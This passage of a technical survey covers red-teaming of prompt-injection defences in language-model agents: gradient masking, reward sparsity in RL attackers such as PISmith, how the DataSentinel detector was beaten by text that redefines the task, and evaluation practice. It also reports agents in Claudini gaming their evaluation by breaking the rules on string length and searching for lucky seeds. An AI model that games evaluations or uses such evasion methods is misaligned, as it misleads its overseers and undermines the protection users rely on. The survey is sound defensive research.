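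*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts numerical difficulties as a form of gradient masking. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an input is needed to fool a network. The paper shows that masking can make this estimate too high, even though computing it doesn't require running an attack.

### Why a weak attack in training rewards masking

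Adversarial training can produce masking without anyone designing it in. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied networks trained against attacks that take a single gradient step. Call the change that such an attack finds $\delta_{\text{weak}}(\theta)$. It depends on the defender's parameters $\theta$, because the attack uses the defender's gradient. Training then minimises

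$$L\big(\theta,\;x+\delta_{\text{weak}}(\theta)\big),$$

and there are two ways to make this small. The defender can become robust to every permitted change, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each picture that a single gradient step leads to a harmless change. The training loss is low in both cases. In the second, it is far below the loss under the worst permitted change.

Researchers found that adversarial training hid weaknesses in Inception v3, a large image classifier, instead of removing them. A single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a longer attack could reach on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average size of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17 after adversarial training, but they had become a poor guide to the loss slightly further from the input.

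The adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of the attack images made from another network's gradients, but only 26.6% of those made from its own. Inception v4, an ordinary network, misclassified 31.1% of the images made from the adversarially trained network's gradients, compared with 39.2% of those made from the ordinary Inception v3. So adversarial training had weakened the images the attack produced, not just taught the network to recognise the attack.

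Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designer wanted. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same "pseudo-robust" networks. According to the paper, training on multi-step attacks gives real robustness but takes a lot of computation.

Another solution is to train the defender partly on attacks made from separate, fixed networks. Changes to the defender can't weaken those attacks, so it has to learn to resist them. RETA's stored prompt injections have the same advantage, although they may miss weaknesses that appear later.

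### What happens when the attacker sees only outcomes

Black-box attacks query the defender without using its gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect them, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes. Most learned attackers of language models work this way, because they need only the defender's responses.

Some attacks on language models can still find weaknesses despite gradient masking. Masking would make GCG's shortlist of token swaps worse, but testing the candidates would still reveal a swap that worked.

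Gradient masking can hinder a reasoning attacker that writes a gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues asked language-model agents to break 51 implementations of published image defences. The best agent on these defences, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computed gradients for 22 of them but produced a working iterative attack on only 11. One agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that only summed the pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents never found the right fix. The agents used models from early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

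Attackers that see only outcomes have a different problem. With GRPO, as in the earlier example, they learn nothing from a group whose attacks all earn the same reward. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attacks contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

With $p=0.001$ and groups of 16, the attacker can learn from about 1.6% of groups. A batch of 64 groups contains 1,024 attacks, but on average only one of its groups is informative, and more than a third of batches have none. If the defender improves and $p$ falls to 0.0001, only 0.16% of groups are informative.

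Training can then hide a weakness much as single-step training does. Suppose a defender is vulnerable to many wordings of an attack, and learns to refuse all of them except a few that the attacker writes once in 1,000 attempts. The measured success rate falls to 0.1%, but the worst-case rate is still 100%. Because the attacker rarely writes the remaining wordings, training rarely rewards it for finding them or penalizes the defender for failing on them, and so does little to change either one.

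This is only analogous to gradient masking. A masked gradient can point in the wrong direction, so taking more steps may not help. When rewards are rare, collecting more samples does help because a reward usually comes from an attack that really worked, although collecting enough of them may be impractical.

The published comparisons are looser. Tramèr and colleagues warned that training a model to generate attacks would need careful tuning, because training might reach a similar false minimum if the generator or the classifier overpowered the other. Ma and colleagues cite the broken image defences as a precedent for prompt-injection defences that do well only against fixed attacks. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the learning problem in detail in *PISmith* and call it reward sparsity.

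### How PISmith learns from rare successes

Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a language model that its developers had trained to ignore prompt injections. They found that standard GRPO failed for two reasons.

First, the attacker overfits to its few early successes. It writes increasingly similar attacks, which makes it less likely to discover others, and eventually it stops exploring. Standard GRPO includes a penalty that discourages this narrowing, but it also keeps the attacker close to its original model, which has little knowledge of effective attacks.

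PISmith replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the attacker's token choices are. The bonus is largest when no attacks succeed and shrinks to a tenth of that once half of them do. It switches off when entropy is above a set level, because too much randomness would turn the attacks into nonsense.

The second reason is that failures dominate the update even when a group contains a success. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

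$$\gamma=1+4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}$$

when the group's average reward $\bar r$ is below 0.5. In a group of 15 with one success, standard GRPO gives the success an advantage of +3.74 and each failure −0.27, so the 14 failures together have as much weight as the success. PISmith multiplies the success by about 4.5, which raises its advantage to +16.7.

When all 15 attacks fail, their advantages are zero, so this multiplication has no effect. The attacker needs the entropy bonus to find its first successful attacks, and the results of removing each part fit this explanation.

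| Attacker's training | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

These figures are averages over 13 benchmarks. The attackers all faced the same defender, started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 100 examples. If the developers had tested Meta-SecAlign with standard GRPO alone, they might have concluded that it resisted 95% of attacks. On one benchmark with long documents, standard GRPO never succeeded, even with ten attempts per case, while PISmith succeeded in 99% of cases.

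PISmith's failures don't prove that a defender is robust either. When it attacked an agent based on GPT-5-nano, 24% of its attempts succeeded. After Yin and colleagues added a more varied set of training tasks, the rate rose to 52%. PISmith had missed many weaknesses that its learning method could find, because its earlier training tasks were too narrow.

### Other ways to give the attacker a signal

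When developers train language models on mathematics, they sometimes discard groups of answers that all get the same reward, and sample new ones. Yin and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit training an attacker against a strong defence, because it would discard almost every group. If each attack had a 0.001 probability of success, the attacker would have to write about 64,000 attacks to fill a batch with 64 useful groups of 16.

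*Learning to Inject* (2026) adds a reward that doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. A feedback model compares each new attack with the best one so far, and the attacker gets a larger reward if the new attack is rated more likely to work. As in AdvGame, the attacker can then learn even when both attacks fail. But if the feedback model's ratings are inaccurate, the attacker might learn to write attacks that are rated highly and still fail against the defender.

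AutoDojo gives the attacker a more direct signal by counting each injection's successes over several user requests. Ma and colleagues point out that a single success could be luck, whereas the count shows which injections work reliably. An injection that works in 3 of 20 cases can rank above one that works in only 1. If no injection works, the counts are all zero and the attacker still can't use them to rank the injections.

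It may be easier to change the defender. Yin and colleagues say that an attack's difficulty depends on the defence and is hard to adjust. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) adjusts it by training the attacker against a sequence of different models, using PISmith's algorithm at every stage. The researchers chose PISmith because it was already designed for sparse rewards, so a weak algorithm would not explain why their attackers failed to start learning against frontier models. GPT-Red's pool of defenders may help in the same way, since the attacker can learn from the weaker ones while it still fails against the strongest.

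### Other reasons for a low success rate

Reward sparsity is easy to confuse with other problems that also lower the measured success rate.

| Problem | Do working attacks still exist? | What can the attacker learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sparsity | Yes, but the attacker almost never writes one | Very little, because most groups have equal rewards |
| Strategy collapse | Possibly, outside its narrow range | Mostly variations on what it already writes |
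| Judge error | Yes, and it may already have found them | The judge's mistakes |
| Blanket refusal | No, if a refusal always counts as safe | Nothing, because there is nothing to find |

Sparse rewards can cause strategy collapse, as they did when an attacker trained with standard GRPO targeted Meta-SecAlign, but collapse can also happen without them. In Tava's experiments, the attackers' range of strategies narrowed while more than half of their attacks were still succeeding.

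Judge errors do more harm when real successes are rare. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works, and the judge also marks one failure in 200 as a success. About five out of six rewards then go to failed attacks. Giving rare successes extra weight, as PISmith does, would mostly reinforce those mistakes. If the judge instead marked real successes as failures, more groups would have equal rewards, and the result would look just like sparse rewards.

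Blanket refusal stops attacks, but it also stops the user's legitimate tasks. Yin and colleagues tested several filters and other defences on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found none that combined high usefulness with low attack success. The defences that resisted PISmith best did so largely by blocking harmless and malicious content alike. The main fault of such a defence shows up on ordinary tasks, so a better attacker wouldn't reveal a hidden weakness in it.

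### Does reinforcement learning mask the defender's gradients?

Many of the language-model defenders discussed so far also learn by reinforcement learning, which may affect their gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in image classifiers. Their network earned a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. During training, it picked a label at random half the time.

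The reinforcement-learned networks looked much more robust to PGD. The next table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR10. APGD-CE is a stronger gradient attack than PGD, and Square uses random search instead of gradients.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Adversarial training | Reinforcement learning and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, using the network's own gradients | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
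| PGD images made from the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| PGD images made from the adversarially trained network | 7.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 22.6% |
| APGD-CE | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the apparent improvement in robustness is gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 55.8% when PGD used the network's own gradients, but 8.3% on adversarial images made using an ordinary network. So more than nine in ten images could be changed to fool it, but PGD couldn't find most of those changes from the network's gradients. The improvement also almost disappeared under the APGD-CE and Square attacks.

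Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the network's gradients. During the attack, these were about a sixth as large as the ordinary network's, and their directions were unstable, so successive steps partly cancelled out. They prove that small gradients limit how much PGD can raise the loss in a given number of steps, and that the margin can't fall far if PGD ends up close to where it started. But these results concern the path PGD takes, so they don't rule out a better attack elsewhere in the permitted set.

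They acknowledge that reinforcement learning leaves the successful attacks in place and isn't enough by itself. They still see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to use a more sophisticated attack than PGD. That benefit seems small, because an attacker only needs to train an ordinary network and use its gradients. In their experiments, training the ordinary network took about 20 minutes on one GPU, while training the reinforcement-learned network took about five hours.

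The combination with adversarial training is more promising. It did better than adversarial training alone under every attack in the table, including Square, which masking can't directly affect, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the PGD result still greatly overstates the improvement, since accuracy fell from 48.6% to 22.6% on images made from the adversarially trained network. The reinforcement-learned networks also trained for 20 times as many passes through the data, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

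These were small convolutional networks, and Zou and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If it does, it could make a defender trained by reinforcement learning look stronger against GCG than it is. The effect wouldn't explain a low success rate for GPT-Red or PISmith, which learn from what the defender does.

Gradient masking in its original form is a more direct concern when developers train a language model against disturbances to its internal activations, as in LLM-LAT. Activations are continuous, so the inner attack can follow gradients, as PGD does with pixels. If that attack is weak, training can lower the loss by making the gradients misleading, as happened with Inception v3. This is a prediction from theory and would need testing. Even without masking, robustness to these disturbances carries over to text only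 if the disturbances cover the activations that a harmful prompt can produce.

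## How can one tell real robustness from an attacker that has stopped finding attacks?

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker could have found a weakness. One way to check is to test the finished defence against a different, stronger attacker. Nasr and colleagues did this with twelve published defences for language models, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

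### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

The twelve defences take four approaches: carefully worded prompts, training on attacks, separate detectors, and secret signals that an injected instruction would disturb. Nasr and colleagues ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave the attacker a large budget, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break the defence at all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

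The table shows some of their results for agents on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template. In the search attack, a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
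| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The fixed template attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Anyone who tested a defence on this model with that attack alone would have reported perfect protection, whatever the defence did. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini against the search attack, but the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

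Adapting attacks by hand doesn't always solve the problem. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks, template attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at most 0.4% of the time, and attacks the researchers designed for the scenarios raised this only to 2.1%. They concluded that attack development is lagging behind defence development. The 75% in the table comes from different tasks and allows many attempts per scenario, so we can't compare the figures directly. But it suggests that the 2.1% reflects the limits of the attacks as much as the strength of the model.

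Three of the twelve defences relied on training, and they did no better than the rest. Attacks trained with reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks failed as soon as the attacker adapted. Adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the space of attacks that the optimisation covered.

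That distinction favours the co-training systems over RETA's stored attacks, but the evidence for the successful kind of training comes from images. Nasr and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6, MAGIC's defender or any other language model that had trained against a learned attacker. Training on existing attacks also had some value. When the search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, it took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the Llama model Meta-SecAlign was built from.

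### DataSentinel and its inner attack

One of the twelve defences, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), did optimise attacks during training. It trains a detector for prompt injections using a minimax objective much like Mądry's. The detector is a language model instructed to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an injected instruction, the model may follow it and fail to repeat the key, and the system then flags the text. Because the detector works best when it is easy to distract, training deliberately makes it more vulnerable to injections.

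Let $\ell_g(k\mid x)$ measure how far the detector $g$ is from repeating the key $k$ when it reads text $x$, and let $\ell_f(y_e\mid x_c)$ measure how far the application's own model $f$ is from giving the attacker's desired answer $y_e$ when it reads the contaminated text $x_c$. Slightly simplified, the objective is

$$\min_g\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell_g(k\mid x_c)-\alpha\,\ell_f(y_e\mid x_c)\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_g(k\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

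The attacker tries to minimize both inner losses, so that the detector repeats the key and the application performs the attacker's task. The detector is trained to repeat the key on clean text but not on contaminated text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance these aims.

Solving the inner problem properly would take a separate search for every pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task. Liu, Jia and colleagues instead sampled only one attacker's task in each round and used GCG to optimise a single string, placed between the clean text and the injected instruction, for all the pairings. They acknowledge that sharing one string may weaken the attack. In their own tests, the detector missed at most 7% of the existing attacks and almost never flagged clean text.

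Nasr and colleagues then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it write a whole passage of text. The attacker's goal was to make an application switch from its assigned task, such as judging the sentiment of a message, to another, such as classifying spam. It got past the detector in every case, and the application performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the existing task rather than announcing a new one.

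The attacker's scores were all low at first. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and then improved them quickly. A tester who stopped before then would have seen a flat curve and a detector that looked secure. The attacker got past the flat stretch partly because its score was graded, based on the probabilities the models assigned to the target answer and the secret key.

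This result shows that DataSentinel's inner attack was far from the maximum in the formula. The shared string can't be the only reason, because Liu, Jia and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks that could change the entire text, and the detector still caught nearly all of them when the attacker's task differed from the user's. Their search was probably too weak as well as too narrow.

The new attacker differed from the old one in its search method, the texts it could write and the feedback it got. It had also read the method section of the DataSentinel paper. Any of these could explain its success. The result doesn't show that minimax training doesn't work, because with an exact inner maximisation the detector would have trained on the attack that later beat it. It also doesn't show that the detector had masked gradients, since neither group reports a test for that.

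The obvious experiment would be to retrain the detector against the stronger attacker and then test it with a new one. Retraining might not be enough, though, because Nasr and colleagues think that attacks which redefine a task could be very hard to detect. If no setting of the detector's weights separates these attacks from ordinary text, training against a stronger attacker would expose the problem but couldn't solve it.

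### Can reasoning agents work around masked gradients?

A person who suspects that a defence masks its gradients can read the code, find the step responsible and write an attack that avoids it. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language-model agents can do the same for image defences. It includes 51 implementations from research projects and 24 defences from a self-study course, whose teachers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. The agents never repaired an obfuscated gradient in the research implementations. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half.

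In their March 2025 preprint, Carlini and colleagues report that an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 17% of the real implementations. Elsewhere the preprint gives the second figure as 13%, as does the published version from July 2025. In the published version, an agent based on Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Claude Opus 4 therefore did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises, but its success rate on real implementations was more than twice the published 13%.

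Much of this gap seems to come from software engineering rather than masked gradients. The preprint's best agent on real code got only 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow. The exercises are versions of published defences, so the agents can evidently carry out many of the attacks once the code is clear. But Carlini and colleagues don't report how many of the exercises involve masking, and some of the solutions may have been in an agent's training data.

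These results are more than a year old, and newer agents have done well on a related problem. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them develop better ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas, but their best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases against the largest version of Meta-SecAlign. The best existing method had reached 82% after automatic tuning. The agents developed their algorithm on other models, without attacking Meta-SecAlign during development.

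So agents can improve gradient attacks, at least when they have a library of earlier work to build on. The experiment didn't test whether they can recognise a misleading gradient. They may not need to, since an agent can also attack without gradients. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), research agents studied how other agents fail and wrote attacks from what they learned. With one attempt per new case, they succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best search method, and used fewer queries. A research agent is therefore a useful addition to a developer's tests, but its failure to break a defence doesn't rule out gradient masking.

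### Testing a finished defender

The developer should first freeze the defender, since results against an earlier version may not apply to the final one. Telling the attackers how the defence works also helps. Against MELON with a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, which avoids judging one defence by attacks that suit another.

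#### Checking the judge

Everything else depends on the scores, so people should read a sample of both successful and failed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat a string many times. This raised its score because language models tend to continue a repetition, but it didn't show a weakness in the defence. The agents in Claudini also began to game their evaluation in one run, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved their training scores but not their results on new cases.

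If the readers overturn many successes, the attacker has learned from false rewards and may have neglected real weaknesses. The developer should then fix the judge and retrain the attacker, not just correct the rate. If the readers overturn many failures, the defender is weaker than the scores suggest.

#### Training two new attackers

The central test uses two attackers that train against the frozen defender. One starts from scratch. The other starts from saved attackers that beat earlier versions of the defender, and so already knows something about its weaknesses. The combination of results is more informative than either alone:

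| | The experienced attacker succeeds | The experienced attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| The new attacker succeeds | Working attacks are easy to find, and the attacker used in training had been missing them | The old attacker's habits probably keep it from exploring, as in strategy collapse |
| The new attacker fails | Working attacks exist, but a beginner rarely earns a reward and so can't learn to find them | The defender may be robust, or both attackers may be too weak |

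To interpret the bottom right-hand cell, the developer has to know whether the attackers work. The simplest check is to train them the same way against the model from before adversarial training. An attacker that fails there too is no use as a test. A harder check is to plant a known weakness in a copy of the defender, one that only a rare kind of attack can reach, and see whether the attackers find it. The attackers should also do well against models they weren't trained against, which MAGIC's attacker failed to do in the DACE experiments.

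Researchers sometimes discard a weak attacker, which is reasonable as long as they say so. *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo on an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper left it out of the stress tests because it put too little pressure on the defences, rather than counting its failure as a success for the paper's own defence.

#### Replaying old attacks

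Replaying every attack that worked on an earlier version takes little compute, because it requires no training. If an old attack works again, the defender has lost a protection it once had, and the developer should look for other lost protections. If none works, this shows only that the defender still resists those particular texts, which it may have memorised. Testing slightly reworded versions can help to show whether it has. If the rewordings get through while the originals fail, the defender has learned to recognise the texts and not the strategy behind them.

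#### Comparing attackers with and without gradients

An attacker with access to the defender's weights can do everything that an attacker without access can, so it should succeed at least as often. When the attacker with access does worse against an image classifier, researchers usually suspect gradient masking. Against RPO, a defensive prompt for preventing jailbreaks, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time with gradients and 98% with reinforcement learning, which gives no sign of masking.

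A larger gap would be harder to interpret for text than for images, because gradient attacks on language models are unreliable even when nothing masks the gradient. A more direct check is to measure whether the token swaps that the gradient ranks highest raise the loss more than random swaps do. If they do on the original model but not on the defended one, training has made the gradient less informative, and the developer should disregard any low success rate from a gradient attack.

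#### Raising the budget

The developer should keep increasing the number of attempts until further ones bring no new successes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections broke Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The success rate was still rising at a hundred attempts, so 63% isn't an upper limit. Later models do better. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, while those on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within fifteen. These figures stop at fifteen attempts and don't show where either model's success rate levels off.

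A curve that levels off may only show that one attacker has stopped finding attacks. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Because results vary so much between runs, they suspect that several independent runs would achieve more than one longer run. The developer should therefore repeat the test from different starting points and count a scenario as broken if any run breaks it. It also makes sense to try a longer run, since with DataSentinel the attacker succeeded after a flat stretch.

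If the curve never levels off, cost may be a more useful measure than a success rate. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

#### Using other kinds of attacker, including people

Attackers of the same kind can miss the same attacks, so adding more of them may not help. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with the search attack, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. People therefore found attacks in about nine scenarios where the search had failed.

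The comparison favours the people, because it sets up to several hundred of them against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. GPT-Red later did far better than the human competitors in another set of scenarios, so people may no longer be the strongest attackers overall. They are still worth including, because even weaker attackers are useful if they find something that the others missed.

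If only one attack family succeeds, the developer has found a weakness that the others miss, and should report that family's success rate. If all the families fail with large budgets but succeed against the original model, that is about the strongest evidence of real robustness that testing can provide.

#### Measuring ordinary performance

Finally, the developer has to check whether the defender still does its job. *AutoDojo* also tested defences on AgentDyn's tasks, where undefended agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.7% and 36.7% of ordinary tasks. With Protect AI's detector, both completed 1.7%.

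One set of ordinary tasks may not reveal how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent can use, preserved performance on AgentDojo but left both agents completing fewer than 7% of the AgentDyn tasks. A defence can also reduce performance only during an attack. In APEX, a defence from the company StackOne rejected more of the agent's actions under adaptive attacks, and its lower attack success rate came largely from the agent completing fewer legitimate tasks. Developers should therefore measure ordinary performance with and without an attack, and compare defenders only at similar levels of usefulness.

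The attacks found this way are valuable training data, but a defender that trains on them needs new attackers for its next evaluation. Otherwise, the developer will again be measuring how well the defender handles attacks it has seen. Nasr and colleagues warn against making a particular attack the target of a defence.

### What no test can prove

A test can't establish that no successful attack exists, however many attackers fail. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts and every one fails, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3% in scenarios like those tested. This bound doesn't cover attacks that this attacker never writes, or attackers developed later.

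Against Meta-SecAlign, for example, the best attack available before Claudini failed on 18% of the test cases, while the agents' algorithm succeeded on every case. The model hadn't changed, so the cases that the earlier attack missed had been vulnerable all along.

To rule out an attack altogether, a developer needs an argument about how the system works. For example, if an agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, an instruction in that text can't add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their automated tests because the attack was certain to fail in most scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks, since many useful agents have to decide what to do next based on what they have just read.

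## Does the method carry over to images, control, games and other settings?

Learned attackers predate the language-model attackers described so far. Researchers have also trained them against image classifiers, simulated robots and Go programs, and some of these settings avoid problems that make the language-model results hard to interpret. In Go, for example, the rules determine which moves are legal and who won, so an attacker's win can't be due to a judge's mistake.

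| Setting | What the attacker may change | What counts as success | How it finds attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Every pixel, by a small amount | The classifier gives the wrong label | A network that learns from the classifier's gradients |
| Robot control | Forces on the robot, or its sensor readings | The robot does worse at its task | Reinforcement learning |
| Go | Its own moves | It wins the game | Reinforcement learning combined with search |
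| Training data | Every training image, by a small amount | The finished model does worse on clean images | New gradients for each batch |
| Reward models | The whole response | A worthless response outscores a good one | Reinforcement learning from the scores |
| Open-weight models | The model's weights | Behaviour that the safeguards suppressed comes back | Further training of the model |

### Images: learned attackers mostly save time

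PGD runs a new search for every image. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer proposed training a neural network to produce the altered image in a single pass. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Bose and colleagues trained such a generator against a classifier that was also learning, so that the images would fool classifiers the generator had never queried.

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used learned attackers to train a more robust classifier. They tried three attackers. The first received only the image, and the second also received the classifier's gradient for that image. The third changed the image, received the new gradient and then made a second change. The table gives the results on CIFAR10.

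| Attacker used in training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | 1,311 |
| Network that sees the picture | 94.5% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Network that also sees the gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 618 |
| The same, with two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 805 |

Training against the two-step attacker produced a more robust classifier than training against PGD and took about 40% less time. But Jiang and colleagues copied the PGD accuracies from earlier work, so differences in the networks or settings may explain part of the gain. The comparison on CIFAR100, a harder dataset with 100 labels, is more reliable because they trained the PGD classifier themselves. There, the two-step method raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 22.1% to 29.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 62.7% to 61.0%.

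Training against the attacker that saw only the picture produced a classifier that kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy but had no robustness to PGD. The classifier had probably just learned to ignore that attacker's usual perturbations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the missing gradient, which would have shown the attacker how the current classifier responds to a change. They make the same criticism of Baluja and Fischer's method, which they say resists only simple attacks on simple pictures.

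An attacker doesn't always have to observe the defender before it attacks. The attackers in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC don't, and their defenders still became more robust to unfamiliar attacks. One possible reason is that a language model has already learned many ways to phrase a misleading request, whereas the image attacker started with no such knowledge.

As attacks, the learned networks seem to be faster than PGD but not much stronger. Jiang and colleagues' two-step attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier it had trained with to 52.7%, and 100 steps of PGD to 52.1%. The learned attacker in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) did better than hand-designed attacks when each had ten steps, and its lead was largest in the first few. With 40 steps, it did about as well as PGD with 100.

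So a developer with enough computing time can get much the same result from PGD. Zou, Singelée and colleagues were still testing classifiers with hand-designed gradient attacks in 2026.

PGD also gives image researchers an advantage in testing, because it uses the finished classifier's gradients to search for a new attack on each picture, so even a routine test adapts to the defence. The quality of that search matters much more than the number of tries. When Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 random changes on each picture, the two-step classifier was still 83.1% accurate, compared with 54.3% under 20 steps of PGD.

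Gradient masking remains a risk. Jiang and colleagues also added a learned attacker to adversarial interpolation training. Accuracy was 80.9% under 20-step PGD and 73.5% under CW, another gradient attack. Without the learned attacker, the figures were 75.3% and 61.7%. Because accuracy depends so much on the choice of attack, a stronger one might lower it further.

### Control and games with several players

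In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while a second learned agent, the attacker, applied forces to destabilise them. The robot and the attacker took turns learning. Robots trained this way coped better with changed conditions, such as different masses or more friction, than robots trained without an attacker.

The researchers wanted robots that could handle the differences between a simulation and the real world. This is an easier goal than security because those differences, such as in friction, don't adapt to a robot's weaknesses. An attacker that finds a useful range of disturbances can help even if it misses the worst one.

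Huan Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied attackers that alter what a robot senses. If the robot's policy is fixed, the robot is part of the attacker's environment, so finding the best attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The learned attackers were much stronger than earlier hand-designed ones. The researchers then alternated between training the robot and training the attacker.

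Retrained attackers can also undo a defence that seemed to work. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies multi-party games in which the attackers control agents that aren't the victims' direct opponents. The researchers retrained the victims against three attacking agents with fixed behaviour. They report that the resulting robustness collapses when the attackers are retrained and their number changes. Since both changed, we can't tell how much of the collapse came from the retraining.

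In cooperative games, an attacker whose only objective is to make its partner fail can stop doing its own part of the job. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a game in which two agents collect coins. Every agent tested with an ordinary attacker scored zero, however good it was, because the attacker collected nothing. Training with such an attacker would teach the partner nothing useful.

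The paper's alternative is to require the attacker to behave in a way that would make sense with at least one partner. Attackers trained under this restriction found real weaknesses. In a cooking game, for example, they exposed a case where two agents blocked each other because each assumed the other would move. Training against these attackers produced agents that scored well against more than one kind of restricted attacker. The restriction has the same purpose as GPT-Red's validity checks.

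### Go: nine rounds of training and a new attacker

Go is the most informative of these settings because researchers repeatedly trained new attackers against defenders that had finished training, and reported the resources each one required. Go should also favour the defender, because the strongest programs play far better than any person, the game is zero-sum, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

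Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

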